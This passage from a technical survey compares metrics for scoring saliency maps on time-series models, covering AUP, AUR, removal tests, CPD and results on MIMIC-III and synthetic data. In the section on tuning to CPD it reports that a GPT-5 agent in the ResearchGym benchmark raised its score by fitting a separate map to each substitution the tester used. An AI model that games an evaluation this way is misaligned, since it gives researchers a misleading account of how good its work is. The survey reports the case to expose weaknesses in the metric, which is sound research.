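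Two details of the rescaling step can change the results a good deal. The first is whether the experimenter takes absolute values before rescaling. Suppose the scores in a map run from −0.2 to 0.1. Rescaling the signed scores sends −0.2 to 0 and 0.1 to 1, so a cell with no effect gets 0.67. Taking absolute values first gives that cell 0 and makes the cell at −0.2 the most important in the map. The second detail is whether the smallest and largest scores come from one series or from a whole batch. In a batch, one series with unusually large scores pushes the scores of all the others towards zero.

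Papers rarely state these choices. The *White Box Metrics* page of the tint documentation, which covers the scoring code in Enguehard's time_interpret library, lists normalisation as the default but doesn't specify either detail. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, another toolkit for evaluating explanations, include normalisation and the use of signed or unsigned scores among the settings that usually affect results significantly.

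AUROC and AUPRC avoid the problem of scale because they depend only on the order of the cells by score, so stretching or shifting all the scores in a map changes neither metric. AUPRC, for example, is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, with the threshold on neither axis.

AUPRC is stricter than AUROC when the planted map marks very few cells. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) calculates both scores for Spike, where a series has at most one marked cell out of 240. If a method ranks that cell fourth, AUROC is 0.99 and the paper's version of AUPRC is 0.125. If it ranks the cell tenth, AUROC is still 0.96, but AUPRC drops to 0.05.

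### AUR is the average score of the marked cells

AUR has a simpler form than its definition suggests. Recall at threshold $\tau$ is the fraction of marked cells with $m_c \ge \tau$. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, a marked cell with a score of 0.3 counts as selected for the first 0.3 of the way and then drops out, so it contributes 0.3 to the integral. In general,

$$\mathrm{AUR} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{c \in A} \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[m_c \ge \tau]\, d\tau = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{c \in A} m_c .$$

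AUR is therefore the average rescaled score of the marked cells. The scores of the unmarked cells affect it only through the rescaling.

Take a series of ten cells, four of them marked, and five possible saliency maps:

| Saliency map | Scores of the 4 marked cells | Scores of the 6 unmarked cells | AUP | AUR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | all 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
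| Nearly binary | 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 | all 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Binary with two errors | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| One dominant score | 1, 0, 0, 0 | all 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All ones | all 1 | all 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

AUR measures how sharp a map is as well as how many marked cells it finds. The graded map and the nearly binary map both put every marked cell above every unmarked one, but their AURs are 0.40 and 0.95. Even the binary map that misses a marked cell and selects an unmarked one has a higher AUR than the graded map. The map of all ones, which contains no information, has a perfect AUR. This last case is idealised, because the rescaling formula would divide zero by zero, but lowering one unmarked cell to 0 avoids that and leaves AUR at 1.

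AUP also depends on scale. In the map with one dominant score, the top cell is marked, but all six unmarked cells outscore the other three marked cells, so AUROC is 0.25, which is worse than random. AUP is still 0.91, because every threshold above 0.1 selects only the top cell. A method can therefore get a high AUP from a few very large scores on marked cells, even if it ranks the other cells badly.

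Crabbé and van der Schaar add two measures, computed only over the marked cells. Mask information, $-\sum_{c \in A} \ln(1 - m_c)$, grows as the scores of the marked cells approach 1, and higher is better. Mask entropy, $-\sum_{c \in A} [m_c \ln m_c + (1 - m_c) \ln (1 - m_c)]$, is largest when those scores are near 0.5 and zero when they are exactly 0 or 1, and lower is better.

In an example with ten cells, three scores of 0.9 and seven of 0 have about the same information, 6.9, as ten scores of 0.5. The first map's entropy is 0.98 and the second's is 6.93, which matches the impression that the first is easier to read. But information is infinite at a score of 1, so in practice scores have to stay slightly below 1, and the total for a nearly binary mask depends heavily on how close to 1 the software allows. Entropy can also mislead, because a map that gives every marked cell a 0 has the best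 possible entropy even though it misses all of them.

AUR, information and entropy all reward scores close to 1 on the marked cells, so a map of nearly all ones does well on all three. Only AUP directly penalises a method for selecting unmarked cells. Papers that report all four measures therefore do not offer four separate pieces of evidence for recovery.

### The white-box results

The white-box test shows how much sharpness matters, because the correct contribution of every cell is known there. On Rare-Time, where the hand-written function sums the squares of 125 salient readings, Liu and colleagues report these scores:

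| Method | AUP | AUR | Information (÷ 10⁴) | Entropy (÷ 10²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 47.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 47.61 |
| Shapley value sampling | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 47.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.67 | 8.68 | 37.24 |
| Extrmask | 1.00 | 0.88 | 16.40 | 13.10 |
| ContraLSP | 1.00 | 0.97 | 19.51 | 4.65 |

Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from randomly sampled feature orderings, gets the same AUR as Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion because the function is a sum of squares. With a zero baseline, all three methods should give a salient cell the score $x^2$ and every other cell 0.

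The value of 0.13 follows from the noise in the data. After rescaling, AUR is the average of the 125 squared readings divided by the largest of them. For normally distributed readings, the largest of 125 squares is typically between seven and eight times the average, which gives an AUR of about 0.13. A method that reports exactly what each cell added to the output will therefore get 0.13 on this test. Liu and colleagues appear to have rescaled each series separately, because AUR would have been about 0.06 if they had used the largest score among all 100 series.

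Crabbé and van der Schaar found almost the same numbers, with an AUR of 0.68 for Dynamask and 0.14 for Integrated Gradients. Both methods have a near-perfect AUP. A threshold just above zero would select practically all the salient cells in the Integrated Gradients map and hardly anything else. Its low AUR means that most of those cells have small scores. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that Dynamask "identifies a significantly higher portion of features that are truly salient".

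A high AUR is still useful to a reader who wants a list of the cells that the function uses. With a cutoff of 0.5, the Integrated Gradients map shows about six of the 125 salient cells, while a ContraLSP map shows nearly all of them. The graded Integrated Gradients map is better for seeing how much each cell contributed, because a reading of 2 added 4 to the output and a reading of 0.1 added only 0.01.

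Liu and colleagues also report scores for the version of Rare-Time with two groups of series, one of which uses the square of the sum. Dynamask's AUR falls to 0.51 and Extrmask's to 0.83, while ContraLSP still reaches 0.94. Integrated Gradients has an AUP of 1.00 and an AUR of 0.15. This AUP implies that Liu and colleagues' code removed the signs of the scores before rescaling them. Some salient cells in the second group lower the output and so have negative scores. Rescaling signed scores would have placed the irrelevant cells, which score zero, above these salient cells, and precision would have been very poor at low thresholds.

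### Different scores for the same methods on State

The white-box results agree well between papers, but the results on State do not. Each entry below gives AUP and then AUR.

| Method | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Enguehard | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.36, 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56, 0.78 | 0.92, 0.45 | 0.93, 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57, 0.20 | 0.92, 0.45 | 0.93, 0.35 |
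| GradSHAP | 0.49, 0.62 | 0.85, 0.41 | 0.88, 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.44 | 0.95, 0.32 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.87, 0.39 | 0.90, 0.30 |
| FIT | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.59 |
| Extrmask | – | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.87, 0.77 |

Dynamask had by far the best AUP in 2021 but the worst by 2024, while Integrated Gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.93. Each paper trained its own network, but that is unlikely to explain all of the change, because FIT's scores hardly changed. Enguehard attributes some of the differences to "a few issues" in the original Dynamask code and cites three public bug reports without describing them.

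For Integrated Gradients, the treatment of signs is a plausible cause. If Crabbé and van der Schaar rescaled signed scores, cells with no effect would have landed somewhere above zero, at a value $z$. Every threshold below $z$ would then select nearly all the cells, giving a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, which is the share of cells that the planted map marks. If the map is otherwise unchanged, its scores become

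$$\mathrm{AUR}' = z + (1 - z)\,\mathrm{AUR}, \qquad \mathrm{AUP}' = \frac{z}{3} + (1 - z)\,\mathrm{AUP} .$$

With $z = 0.6$, Enguehard's values of 0.92 and 0.45 become an AUP of 0.57 and an AUR of 0.78. Crabbé and van der Schaar reported 0.56 and 0.78.

Crabbé and van der Schaar found that 87% of cells in the Integrated Gradients maps were above 0.5, compared with 32% for Dynamask, and concluded that Integrated Gradients marks too many cells. But if cells with no effect sat at about 0.6, most of that 87% would come from the rescaling. This account also fits the much smaller gap between the two methods, in the same experiment, on scores that depend only on the order of the cells. Their AUROCs were almost equal, and their AUPRCs were 0.79 for Integrated Gradients and 0.85 for Dynamask. The problem would not have shown up in the white-box results, because the correct scores for a sum of squares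 are never negative.

However, the same shift does not explain the other signed methods' scores. It can only raise AUR, and DeepLIFT's AUR was lower in 2021 than in the later papers. For LIME, the shift that reproduces the AUR of 0.50 would give an AUP of about 0.87, but the reported AUP was 0.49. So signs may explain the result for Integrated Gradients, but something else must have differed too, and the close match could be partly luck.

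Signs cannot explain the fall in Dynamask's AUP, because a mask has no negative values. If a map is nearly binary, its precision and recall barely change with the threshold, so its AUP and AUR can be used to estimate how many cells it selects. By this estimate, Dynamask selected about 27% of the cells in its own paper, 36% in Enguehard's and 73% in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Its AUP in Liu and colleagues' experiment was 0.36, barely above the 0.33 that random selection would give. The mask there seems to have kept most of the input almost indiscriminately, which also explains its high AUR.

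Different settings could produce such a mask. For example, a stricter limit on Dynamask's prediction error leads to a larger mask. In Enguehard's experiments on State, Extrmask's scores changed a lot with the weight of the size penalty. Extrmask had an AUP of 0.63 and an AUR of 0.83 with a weight of 0.1, 0.89 and 0.75 with a weight of 1, and 0.30 and 0.16 with a weight of 10.

Enguehard also tried a deletion game, in which the mask hides as little as possible while pushing the output towards its value for an input of all zeros. AUP fell from 0.885 to 0.346 and AUR rose from 0.781 to 0.863. These scores are close to those Liu and colleagues report for Dynamask. Liu and colleagues say they ran the competing methods from time_interpret and the Dynamask code with the original authors' hyperparameters. The published descriptions therefore don't show whether Dynamask's AUP fell mainly because of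 a fault in the code, the mask settings or the trained network.

### Ties and interpolation

Nearly binary masks are also hard to score, even with scores that depend only on order, because many cells have exactly the same value. Leung and colleagues had this problem when they compared Dynamask with their own method, WinIT, which scores a reading by its effect on predictions over a window of later steps. They used a change-only planted map for State.

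AUPRC depends on how one joins the points on the precision-recall curve. The choice hardly matters for a map with many distinct scores, because it gives many points. The map of all ones in the ten-cell example gives only one point, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4. By convention, the curve starts at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. A straight line between these two points has an area of 0.7 beneath it, which is a high score for a map without information. Average precision uses no interpolation. It multiplies each gain in recall by the precision reached there and adds the products, which gives this map a score of 0.4.

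| Method on State | AUPRC with straight lines | Average precision | Mean rank, best rank for ties | Mean rank, average rank for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.278 | 0.038 | 79.9 | 179.8 |
| WinIT | 0.260 | 0.260 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| FIT | 0.230 | 0.194 | 116.1 | 116.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.022 | 0.022 | 285.1 | 289.0 |

Mean rank is the average position of a marked cell when the cells of a series are sorted by score, so lower is better. Dynamask comes first if tied cells all receive the best rank in their group and straight lines join the points of the precision-recall curve. Averaging the ranks of tied cells instead more than doubles its mean rank, and using average precision instead of straight lines puts it far behind WinIT and FIT. Leung and colleagues stood to benefit from a low score for Dynamask, but they followed Crabbé and van der Schaar's practice and put the figures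 that favour it in their main results and the others in an appendix.

Average precision seems the better choice here. Picking cells at random from a tied group would give roughly constant precision, so the high values along the first part of the straight line don't correspond to any selection the map supports.

The effect may be even larger on Spike, where Leung and colleagues report a perfect mean rank of 1.0 for Dynamask and an AUPRC of 0.503. If the one marked cell ties for first place in a group of $k$ cells, joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines gives an AUPRC of $(1 + 1/k)/2$. A value of 0.503 would mean that roughly 170 of the 240 cells are tied, but the best-rank rule would still rank the marked cell first.

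Crabbé and van der Schaar define AUP and AUR without this ambiguity, since tied cells all drop out at the same threshold. But the code in tint computes both measures by drawing straight lines between the distinct scores in a map. For the binary map with two errors, this gives an AUP of 0.58 and an AUR of 0.88, although both integrals are 0.75. A map with only one distinct score gets 0 on both measures, even though a map of all ones would have an AUR of 1 under the definition. The error is negligible when a map contains many closely spaced scores, as gradient maps usually do.

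## How faithfulness is scored by removing inputs

A faithfulness test runs the trained model, whereas AUP and AUR only compare two tables of numbers. In the most common kind, the removal or deletion test, the experimenter replaces the highest-scored cells of a series with substitute values and measures how much the model's output changes. If the model depends on those cells, the change should be large. This test needs no planted map, so it also works on real data. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), a study of models that predict how long an engine will last, traces the procedure to papers led by Samek (2017) and Hooker (2019).

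### Accuracy, cross-entropy, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard real dataset for these tests is MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The model uses 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Jang and colleagues use 22,988 admissions with 32 features, which makes 1,536 cells per patient, and explain a GRU with 200 hidden units. Later papers follow Enguehard, who removed between 10% and 60% of each patient's cells by replacing them with the average of the same feature over that patient's 48 hours. Many experimenters now also test replacing them with zeros.

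Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, $x_K^{\uparrow}$ the series without its $K$ highest-scored cells, and $x_K^{\text{only}}$ the series with nothing but those cells. Four measures are common:

- Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the model still predicts the same class after the removal. Lower is better.
- Cross-entropy compares the model's output after the removal with its original output. Higher is better.
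- Comprehensiveness is the average of $p(x) - p(x_K^{\uparrow})$, the loss of confidence when the top cells go. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the average of $p(x) - p(x_K^{\text{only}})$, the loss of confidence when only the top cells stay. Lower is better.

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's own earlier prediction, rather than with the patient's actual outcome. Jang and colleagues object to measures that use the true outcome because these measures shift attention from the model to the data. Removing a misleading reading can bring a model's predictions closer to the true outcome, even when the model relied on that reading.

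A sufficiency score of zero means that the top cells alone reproduce the model's original confidence. Scores can also be negative, and by convention these rank as better than zero, even though they mean that the selected cells exaggerate the prediction. For example, a score of −0.08 means that the model became more confident by 8 percentage points when it lost most of its input.

### When effects cancel

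All four measures remove the chosen cells together. Jang and colleagues argue that this penalises a map for finding cells that pull the prediction in opposite directions. Suppose a model's output is 0.4 plus the effects of eight cells: +0.3, −0.3, +0.2, −0.2, and four of +0.05. The prediction is 0.6. Removing the four strongest cells at once leaves it at 0.6, because their effects sum to zero. Removing the four weakest lowers it to 0.4. A test with $K = 4$ would therefore give a better score to the map that picked the weakest cells.

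Something like this probably happens on real records. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports comprehensiveness on MIMIC-III for its own method, TI-SAE. The score rises from 0.082 with 10% of the input removed to 0.200 with 30% removed, then falls to 0.146 with 50% removed. If every removed cell had supported the prediction, the loss of confidence should have kept growing. Some of the cells removed after the first 30% must have been lowering the model's confidence, at least once the earlier ones were gone.

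CPD, the Cumulative Prediction Difference, avoids cancellation by removing one cell at a time and adding up the sizes of the changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1 .$$

Here $F$ is the full list of class probabilities, and the norm adds up the absolute changes in all of them. Jang and colleagues sort the cells by absolute score, so that a strongly negative cell goes as early as a strongly positive one. CPP, the Cumulative Prediction Preservation, starts from the other end of the ranking:

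$$\mathrm{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow}) \big\|_1 ,$$

where $x_k^{\downarrow}$ is the series without its $k$ lowest-scored cells. A good map should have a high CPD and a low CPP.

In the eight-cell example with $K = 4$, three possible maps get these scores:

| Map | Cells removed first | Change when removed at once | CPD | CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
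| Ranks cells by the size of their effect | +0.3, −0.3, +0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ranks the weakest cells highest | four of +0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gives cells with negative effects a score of 0 | +0.3, +0.2, +0.05, +0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

(The figures follow the probability of one class. With two classes, every gain for one is a loss for the other, so the formulas would give twice these values for CPD and CPP.)

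CPD ranks the first map highest, which is right if the aim is to find the cells with the largest effects. The one-shot test ranks the third map highest, which can also be defended, because someone who wants to know which readings support a diagnosis may reasonably prefer a map that leaves out the readings against it. The one-shot test is plainly wrong only in ranking the second map above the first.

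*NVExplain* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, uses a metric closely related to the CPD and CPP pair. The metric is the cumulative damage to a forecast when the top-ranked inputs are removed, minus the damage when the bottom-ranked ones are removed.

### The results on MIMIC-III

Jang and colleagues compared 14 methods on MIMIC-III, replacing removed cells with zeros. One of these methods, TimeX, trains a simpler, interpretable model to imitate the original, and another, TimeX++, is a later version of TimeX. In the table below, CPD uses the top 50 or 100 cells, and the other columns use the top 20%. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are in percentage points.

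| Method | CPD, K = 50 | CPD, K = 100 | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.991 | 0.101 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| AFO | 0.120 | 0.177 | 0.975 | 0.121 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| GradSHAP | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.975 | 0.136 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 0.189 | 0.974 | 0.374 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.988 | 0.103 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
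| FIT | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.991 | 0.103 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.989 | 0.106 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.974 | 0.131 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.932 | 0.485 | −8.4 | 23.4 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.921 | 0.301 | −7.1 | 12.7 |
| TimeX | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.974 | 0.117 | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 0.051 | 0.987 | 0.095 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.469 | 0.974 | 0.132 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
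| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.505 | 0.975 | 0.136 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The measures give sharply conflicting results. ContraLSP has the best accuracy and the worst CPD. Extrmask leads on cross-entropy, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but its CPD is well below that of Integrated Gradients. Removing the top 20% of cells in an Integrated Gradients map lowers the model's average confidence by only 0.1 percentage points, yet removing the top 50 cells one by one produces changes that add up to 0.342.

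Cancellation accounts for much of Integrated Gradients' poor performance on the one-shot measures. Jang and colleagues sorted the same Integrated Gradients scores in two ways and removed the top 10% of cells each time. Accuracy was 0.974 when they sorted by absolute value and 0.855 when they sorted by signed value, which removes the cells supporting the prediction first. Extrmask had 0.930 and ContraLSP 0.981 on this test. Lower accuracy is better here, so changing only the sort order moved Integrated Gradients from a mediocre result to the best of the group.

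Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is a flawed measure. Sorted by sign, the Integrated Gradients map beats Extrmask on accuracy, the older measure, and it still has the higher CPD, 0.248 against 0.204. So at least on this model, the advantage of Integrated Gradients over Extrmask can't come purely from the new metric.

ContraLSP's contradictory scores seem to have a different cause, which is the number of cells each test removes. One test removes 50 cells, about 3% of a patient's record, while the other removes 20%, or about 307 cells. ContraLSP's accuracy falls from 0.981 with 10% removed to 0.921 with 20% removed, which suggests that many of its influential cells are in the second 10%.

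ContraLSP's comprehensiveness of 12.7 means that removing 20% of cells lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.127 on average. The other class gained as much, for a total change of at least 0.254. CPD adds up the changes as cells are removed one by one, and that sum can't be less than the overall change, so ContraLSP's CPD at 20% must also be at least 0.254. Its CPD at 10% is only 0.051, so the second 10% must add at least 0.2, about four times as much as the first.

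A likely reason is that ContraLSP's masks are nearly binary. If several hundred cells all have a mask value of 1, the map doesn't rank them, and the first 50 removed may be an arbitrary selection. A tie this large is plausible, since Liu and colleagues set the penalty on mask size far lower for MIMIC-III than for the synthetic data. In that case, ContraLSP's very low CPD at $K = 50$ is good evidence that its map ranks cells badly, but weaker evidence that it selects the wrong ones.

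Jang and colleagues also plot CPP on MIMIC-III as they remove more of the low-scored cells. They report that for learned masks such as Extrmask and ContraLSP, removing these supposedly unimportant cells changes the predictions significantly. Their explanation is that these methods tend to give a score of zero to cells that lower the prediction, like the third map in the eight-cell example. The CPP test then removes those cells first, which changes the output. This fits how learned masks work, because hiding evidence against a prediction does little to weaken it.

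The conflict also appears with other networks. On a convolutional network, removing 20% of the cells by ContraLSP's ranking changed the predicted class for 42% of patients. No other method's ranking changed it for more than 13%. Yet ContraLSP again had the lowest CPD at $K = 50$, 0.132 compared with 0.925 for Integrated Gradients and 1.173 for TIMING. On a Transformer, ContraLSP had the best accuracy, 0.955, and the lowest CPD, 0.011.

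The gradient methods differ little on the GRU. TIMING leads Integrated Gradients by 0.024 at $K = 50$, and each score has a standard error of 0.021. Both methods ran on the same five splits of the data, so the comparison may be more precise than those errors imply. Replacing TIMING's segments with randomly chosen single cells gave scores between 0.350 and 0.354, so the segments added little more than 0.01. The default segment settings were also the best by CPD of the twelve that Jang and colleagues tried.

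The result for feature occlusion is hard to explain, because it scores a cell almost exactly as the first step of CPD does. If it had replaced cells with zeros, no method could beat it at $K = 1$. Its CPD of 0.016 after 50 steps suggests that the implementation used other replacements, perhaps random values.

To further support TIMING, Jang and colleagues show the map for a patient who died and whose predicted risk was 0.625. TIMING and the other signed methods marked lactate, which doctors know is linked to mortality, while the unsigned methods did not clearly mark it. But a map can agree with medical knowledge, or with a planted map, without describing the model correctly.

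### Order and saturation

CPD has weaknesses of its own, and the most basic follows from the triangle inequality:

$$\big\| F(x) - F(x_K^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1 \le \mathrm{CPD}(x).$$

The two sides are equal if each class probability moves in only one direction throughout. Any reversal makes CPD larger than the overall change, because CPD adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, also reveals parts of an input one after another and records each change in the forecast, but keeps the signs, so the changes add up exactly to the difference between the starting forecast and the final one.

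Small, meaningless changes in the output therefore add up. If a model's output changes by 0.002 each time a cell is removed, 100 removals add 0.2 to CPD even if the output ends where it began. A random ordering would show how much of a score comes from such changes. Kechyn includes one, and found across 30 sales series that removing inputs in order of importance moved the forecast significantly faster than removing them at random. Jang and colleagues' tables have no random ordering, so it is unclear whether the scores of around 0.015 for ContraLSP, FIT and feature occlusion are better than chance.

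Jang and colleagues warn that a signed method could inflate CPD by alternating between positive and negative cells, and they say that methods should not use signs to manipulate the order. Alternating would not raise CPD in the eight-cell example, because the effects add up and the order of the top four makes no difference. It works when the output saturates, as probabilities do near 0 and 1.

Suppose four cells contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2 to a patient's log-odds of dying, and nothing else does. The log-odds are 0, so the probability is 0.5. Removing the two positive cells first lowers the probability to 0.12 and then 0.02, and removing the negative cells raises it to 0.12 and then 0.5. The absolute changes add up to 0.96. Alternating between positive and negative cells moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.12 and back twice, for a total of 1.52. Both orders remove the same cells with the same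 effects, and all four cells would tie in a ranking by absolute value.

Measuring changes in log-odds would remove this difference, since both orders give a total of 8. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025), which runs removal tests on clinical models, uses log-odds because probabilities saturate. When CPD is measured in probabilities, patients near the decision boundary contribute most to the average, because a reading that changes the log-odds by 1 moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.23 but a probability of 0.02 by at most 0.03.

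### Zeros, averages and unfamiliar inputs

No removal test can avoid choosing a substitution, and the choice has a large effect on MIMIC-III. With 10% of the cells removed, CPD depends on it as follows:

| Method | CPD with averages | CPD with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.250 | 0.597 |
| GradSHAP | 0.250 | 0.522 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.243 | 0.549 |
| Extrmask | 0.154 | 0.305 |
| AFO | 0.127 | 0.227 |
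| ContraLSP | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| TimeX++ | 0.017 | 0.074 |

TIMING's advantage over the other gradient methods nearly disappears when averages replace the removed inputs, but the gap between gradient methods and learned masks remains. Jang and colleagues found the same gap on five other real datasets, which cover physical activity, boiler faults, epileptic seizures, semiconductor wafers and freezers. Integrated Gradients had a higher CPD than Extrmask and ContraLSP on all five, with either substitution.

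The one-shot measures are even more sensitive to what replaces the removed cells. When Liu and colleagues removed 20% of the cells in their MIMIC-III experiment, ContraLSP's comprehensiveness was 17.4 with zeros but 2.4 with averages, and Extrmask's was 10.8 with zeros and 1.5 with averages. ContraLSP is ahead in both cases, whereas Jang and colleagues found Extrmask ahead with zeros, so the order of the two masks also differs between papers. Liu and colleagues also chose ContraLSP's settings for MIMIC-III by comparing accuracy and cross-entropy, two of the measures they then used to report its success.

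Averages have less effect partly because they leave much of the information in place. If a patient's lactate is high for two days, replacing one reading with the patient's own average puts another high value there. The inputs also include age, gender and ethnicity, which don't change over 48 hours, so replacing them with their averages changes nothing. The test therefore can't detect a model's reliance on age, even if it is heavy.

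Zeros have the opposite problem, because a normal record would not show a heart rate dropping from 80 to 0 for one hour. Zeros may also favor Integrated Gradients, whose usual baseline is zero. The results with averages suggest that this shared baseline is not the main reason for its lead over the learned masks, although it could explain some of the difference in size.

Liu and colleagues measured how unnatural different substitutions are on Rare-Time, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered data and the original. Averages had the highest divergence at 0.073, followed by zeros at 0.052, ContraLSP's learned substitutions at 0.039 and Extrmask's at 0.022. Averages therefore aren't always more realistic than zeros. Both remain common, and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) still fills masked cells with one or the other.

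Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the output may change only because the input has become strange. Their objection applies especially to CPD, which runs the model on a new, partly emptied series at every step. Removing scattered cells also creates many sudden jumps, and a recurrent network may react to the jumps themselves. If so, a map that scatters its top cells could get a higher CPD than one that marks a continuous stretch, even if the network relies equally on both sets of readings.

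More realistic substitutions reduce the problem. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders* replaces removed cells using their neighbourhood. On MIMIC-III, comprehensiveness averaged over removals from 10% to 50% was 0.149 for TI-SAE, 0.086 for both Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP, and 0.028 for Dynamask. These results differ from the pattern in earlier papers. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, which substituted zeros, Dynamask beat both gradient methods on comprehensiveness. The model was also different, so the substitution may not be the whole reason, but the older one-shot measures don't always favour masks over gradients.

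### Tuning a method to CPD

There is little published criticism of CPD itself. The most revealing evidence comes from *ResearchGym*, a benchmark for AI agents (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026). An agent running on GPT-5 received the datasets, code and competing methods from the TIMING paper, but not TIMING itself, and had to invent a better method. It could run the scoring script as it worked. Its main target was the CPD score on PAM, a dataset of movements recorded by body-worn sensors.

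In the best of three runs, the agent's method reached a CPD of 0.589 when averages replaced the removed inputs, compared with 0.463 for TIMING. With zeros it scored 0.525, below both TIMING (0.602) and ordinary Integrated Gradients (0.573). The method was a variant of Integrated Gradients that kept only positive contributions and smoothed the scores. It calculated a separate map for each substitution, explaining the predicted probability for averages and the margin over the next most likely class for zeros.

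A faithful description of a model shouldn't depend on which substitution the tester plans to use, so the run shows that someone can raise CPD by fitting the map to the test. It is only one run, though, and Garikaparthi and colleagues note that a different run was the only one that consistently covered all five data splits. The two other runs scored below Integrated Gradients with averages, so a high CPD was not easy to obtain even with access to the scoring script.

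Garikaparthi and colleagues also put TIMING back into the code and reproduced its published scores with small deviations, but their version of the task leaves out MIMIC-III. Jang and colleagues have released their trained models for every dataset except MIMIC-III, because access to its records is restricted. They warn that the training scripts alone may not fully reproduce the paper's results. The MIMIC-III figures, which contain the sharpest contradictions, are therefore the hardest for others to check.

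### Tests that keep the signs

CPD deals with cancellation by discarding the direction of each change. Another solution is to check whether the map predicts the direction correctly. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews, does this:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random disturbance to the input and $\phi$ is the attribution. The first term is the change the map predicts, and the second is the actual change. For removal tests, one can scale the prediction to equal the sum of the removed cells' scores. In the eight-cell example, a correct signed map predicts no change when the four strongest cells are removed together, and none occurs, so the map receives no penalty.

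Infidelity depends on which disturbances the tester chooses. In the earlier example of $F = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, Integrated Gradients gave each cell 0.5 and TIMING gave each 0.75. Removing one cell lowers the output by 1, so TIMING's 0.75 is closer. Removing both also lowers it by 1, which matches Integrated Gradients' total of 1 but not TIMING's 1.5. Learned masks are at a greater disadvantage because their values have no sign and aren't in units of the output. CPD needs only a ranking, so it can compare all these methods.

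*TimeSliver* (2026) tests positive and negative scores separately. For negative scores, it removes the 2% or 5% of time points that most oppose the prediction and checks whether the model's confidence rises. For positive scores, it retrains the model using only the highest-ranked time points and measures its accuracy. Retraining lets the network adapt to incomplete series. But the retrained network may use the remaining readings differently from the original, so high accuracy shows that those readings contain useful information about the label, not that the original model relied on them.

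## What happens when both scores are applied to the same maps

In 2020, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested the same maps for both recovery and faithfulness. For recovery, they compared each map with the planted map using AUROC and AUPRC. For faithfulness, they replaced each of the highest-scored cells with the same feature's previous reading (carry-forward) and measured how far the network's own AUROC fell. The network's AUROC measures its predictions against the true labels, so it does not depend on the planted map.

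### Early results on Spike, State and Switch-Feature

Each entry below gives the map's AUPRC and then the drop in the network's AUROC. RETAIN is a network that computes attention weights as it predicts, and these weights serve as its saliency map.

| Method | Spike | State | Switch-Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866, 0.323 | 0.171, 0.710 | 0.159, 0.460 |
| AFO | 0.932, 0.344 | 0.025, 0.504 | 0.048, 0.200 |
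| Feature occlusion | 0.894, 0.231 | 0.023, 0.264 | 0.031, 0.058 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.671, 0.375 | 0.041, 0.043 | 0.045, 0.127 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.520, 0.356 | 0.038, 0.047 | 0.043, 0.044 |
| GradSHAP | 0.516, 0.295 | 0.024, 0.252 | 0.036, 0.143 |
| LIME | 0.010, 0.003 | 0.027, −0.040 | 0.034, 0.071 |
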